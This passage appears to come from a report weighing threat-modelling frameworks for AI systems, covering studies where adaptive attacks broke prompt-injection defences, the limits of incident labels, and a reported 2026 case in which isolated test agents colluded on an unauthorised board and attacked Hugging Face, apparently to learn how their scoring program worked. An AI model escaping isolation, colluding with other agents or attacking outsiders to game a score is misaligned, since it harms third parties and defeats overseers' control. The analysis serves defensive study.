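Counting threats can be misleading. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, one team using STRIDE documented 27 threats and another using a variant called eSTRIDE documented 13. The researchers accepted all 13 eSTRIDE threats but only 12 of the STRIDE threats, because the other 15 weren't described in enough detail to judge. Only one team used each method, so differences between the teams may also explain the result.

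None of these experiments tests a combination of AI frameworks, and no published experiment seems to. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could build a copy of the support agent with 12 known weaknesses, including the shared notes and the questions under the help pages. They could then randomly assign teams to use no framework, the OWASP lists alone, or OWASP, ATLAS and SAIF together.

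Every team would need the same number of hours, because otherwise the teams with three frameworks might find more just by looking for longer. The researchers would also need enough teams to tell a real improvement from the luck of having one very good analyst.

### Does finding the threat prevent harm?

A team that finds a threat still needs a control that works. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 20 defences meant to keep a model's behaviour within its rules, and only five had been fully tested against attackers who adapt to the defence. They cite two later studies that ran such tests. In one, attacks broke all eight defences tested against indirect injection, with success rates above 50 percent. In the other, attacks broke all twelve defences tested against injection and jailbreaks, mostly with success rates above 90 percent, although most of those defences had shown rates near zero in their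 original evaluations.

These results cast doubt on the 15 percent figure from the STRIDE-AI trial. Markers around an email help only if the model acts on them, and an attacker who knows about the markers can write an email to get around them.

Controls enforced by ordinary software avoid this problem, but they limit what the system can do. Zhou and colleagues describe a design in which one model plans the actions using only the user's request, and another reads outside text but can't choose tools. This design could suit the mail assistant, because its user is an employee and the attacker is an outsider. It fits the support agent less well, because the customer making the request may also be the attacker.

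### What incident labels can show

OWASP's round-ups cover real incidents rather than laboratory tests, but they are not complete records. The first round-up of 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, and OWASP (2026) says it is not designed to be exhaustive. The second covers April to June and has six selected cases, including technical disclosures as well as incidents. The two periods overlap by eleven days, so adding up their cases could count one twice.

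The third round-up, which OWASP describes as a selection, covers July to September. OWASP matches each case to entries on its 2026 LLM list and its agentic list, and gives the public vulnerability number where there is one.

These labels help a team find examples, so someone who doubts that excessive agency matters can look up a case. But the labels can't show how common a risk is, because OWASP chose the cases, and they can't show that using the list would have prevented any of them.

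A much larger index, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, links each of its more than 7,000 entries to the OWASP lists, ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This 100 percent coverage shows that incidents can be classified after the fact, when whoever assigns the label knows what happened and can usually find a broad entry that fits. The figure would be just as high if none of the organisations involved had used a framework.

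The labels may also depend on who assigns them. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) say that the field still needs clear standards for classifying AI-specific weaknesses. Some causes also go unrecorded, which may partly explain why prompt injection has few recorded incidents even though OWASP ranks it first.

To find out whether a framework prevents incidents, researchers would have to compare organisations that use it with similar ones that don't. Suppose 800 companies use the OWASP list and 80 of them have an incident, while 200 don't use it and 20 have one. All 100 incidents might match an entry on the list, but the incident rate is 10 percent in both groups, so there is no sign that the list helped.

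A smaller test would give two groups of analysts a description of a system as it was before an incident, without telling them what happened. Only one group would have the framework. If that group identified the attack path more often, the framework would have helped people see it in advance. The test would need analysts who hadn't read about the incident, and they could be hard to find for famous cases.

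### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

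The OWASP entries and ATLAS techniques mostly assume that an attacker acts on an AI system. Here the AI system was the attacker, and the victim was another company. Several entries still fit in part:

| Source | Entry | What fits | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OWASP agentic list | Rogue agents | Agents departed from their purpose without an outsider steering them | How to contain agents whose assigned task is to attack |
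| OWASP agentic list | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents influenced one another through messages | The problem was an unauthorised channel, not a forged message on an approved one |
| OWASP LLM list | Excessive agency | Harm followed from what the system was able to do, without an outside attacker | A cyber test needs attack tools, so removing them would defeat its purpose |
| SAIF | Limited powers and observability | The agents' reach needed limits, and staff needed to see what they were doing | A test of whether the isolation holds |
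| ATT&CK | Techniques for attacks on ordinary computer systems | Hugging Face could label the steps of the intrusion | How the testing company should contain its own agents |

ATLAS fits OpenAI's side of the case awkwardly because there was no outside adversary whose goals an analyst could arrange into tactics. Zhou and colleagues' study has the same problem, because its six classes of adversary include users, people who plant content, providers and supply chain attackers, but not the model itself.

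OWASP published the entry on rogue agents in December 2025, seven months before the intrusion. That doesn't show whether OpenAI's team used the list, or what would have changed if it had. The agents were supposed to be isolated, which suggests that somebody foresaw at least part of the danger and chose a control. If so, the main failure was in that control, and another checklist entry would have made little difference unless it led someone to test the isolation.

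The agents' apparent aim is harder to foresee from the frameworks. A team that asks what a thief would want might protect customer records and payment systems but overlook a scoring program. For a system under test, the team also has to ask what would help the system score better, and where the system might look for that outside the test environment.

STRIDE can cover such a case if the team treats the agents as untrusted and draws a trust boundary between them and everything outside the test, including the internet and the other agents. The team then asks what could get out, rather than the usual question of what could get in. The support agent's refund service already treats the agent as untrusted, because its daily cap applies whether a request came from a malicious email or from the agent acting on its own.
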